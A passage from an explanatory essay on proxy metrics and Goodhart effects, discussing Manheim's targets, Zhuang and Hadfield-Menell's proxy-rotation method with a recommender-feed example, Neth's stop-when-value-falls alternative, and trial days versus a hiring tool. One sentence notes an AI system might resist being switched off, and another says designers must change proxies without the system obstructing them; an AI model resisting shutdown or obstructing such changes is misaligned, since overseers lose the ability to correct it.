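A flawed score does less damage if nobody tries to maximise it. Manheim suggests using some metrics as standards to meet. A salesperson who earns a bonus for meeting a target has less reason to pester customers than one who earns more for every sale. An employer could likewise choose at random among applicants above a modest cut-off, so that a CV given an enormous score by mistake would no longer go to the front of the queue. But limits can become targets too. Once airlines had to log their crews' working hours, they tried to schedule crews as close as possible to the legal maximum.

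Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other ways to limit the damage, which work best together. The optimiser keeps constant every attribute that the proxy leaves out, and the designers change the proxy over time. At each step, the proxy covers the attribute that would add the most value per unit of capacity and the one that would add the least, so the optimiser reduces the second to increase the first.

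Suppose the feed starts at (2, 2, 3, 3) for revenue, quality, diversity and well-being. True value is again their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The service first uses up its spare capacity on revenue and quality, and then follows the rule:

| Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | (2, 2, 3, 3) | 10 |
| Revenue and quality | (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3) | 18.8 |
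| Revenue and diversity | (5, 6.40, 5, 3) | 19.4 |
| Quality and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

If the service had kept revenue and quality as its proxy without holding anything constant, it would have ended at 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their combined method leads to the best feasible state if the compactness condition and some further assumptions about the shapes of the value and resource functions hold. The method also requires that the designers can change the proxy whenever they need to, without the system obstructing them.

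Neth objects that the method requires designers to measure the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. In the example, the last step adds well-being to the proxy, but the designers had left it out because they could hardly measure it. They also have to know how much each attribute contributes to true value in every state, and to hold constant attributes they may be unable to observe. If they could do all this, they might not need a proxy.

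Neth's alternative is to build the best proxy available, optimise it, and stop when true value starts to fall. The designers can then look for a better proxy and try again. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. In the rubric experiment on medical questions, for example, a developer who trusted the stronger judge could have stopped when its score peaked.

This approach doesn't guarantee the best result, and true value may fall from the start. It can also be hard to tell when to stop. Harm may appear late, so a feed may damage its community for months before anyone notices. A slow decline may be too small to detect without hundreds of direct assessments. Even a clear decline may have another cause, such as a recession that makes viewers cancel their subscriptions. A company may have legal or institutional reasons to continue, and Neth notes that an AI system might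 resist being switched off.

### Leaving the judgement to people

The remaining option is to stop using the proxy and judge the goal directly. By Neth's rule, this is worth a cost of *c*, in the same units as true value, if *c* is no greater than the ideal proxy loss:

*c* ≤ *u*_best − *u*_proxy

Here *u*_best is the best attainable true value and *u*_proxy the value that the proxy leads to.

People make mistakes too, so in practice the employer should replace *u*_best with what its assessors can achieve. Suppose it hires ten people a year, and someone who fits is worth $20,000 more to it than someone who doesn't. As in the cover letter example, half of applicants would fit. The employer invites 30 applicants at random to a trial day, at $1,500 each. If the assessors misjudge one in ten of those who fit and one in ten of those who don't, about 90% of the people they approve will fit.

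| | First year | After everyone learns the story |
|---|---|---|
| Hires who fit, using the tool | 80% | 50% |
| Hires who fit, using trial days | 90% | 90% |
| Value gained by using trial days | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of trial days | $45,000 | $45,000 |

The employer should keep the tool in the first year and replace it with trial days in the second. A video service can't do the same for every recommendation, because judging each one would cost far more than a better choice is worth.

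Manheim also advises abandoning a metric when the behaviour it encourages does more harm than the measurement does good. An employer that stops using performance data to award bonuses, for example, could still use them to find people who are doing well and ask them to mentor those who are struggling. Manheim cites research on civil servants by Rasul and colleagues, which found that autonomy worked better than extensive measurement.

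People also rely on substitutes when they judge others. Colleagues who rate one another may reward flattery or the appearance of hard work, and the interviewers in Rivera's study used themselves as a proxy for merit. An employer that returns the decision to people therefore still has to tell them what it means by fit and check whether the candidates they choose turn out to have it.
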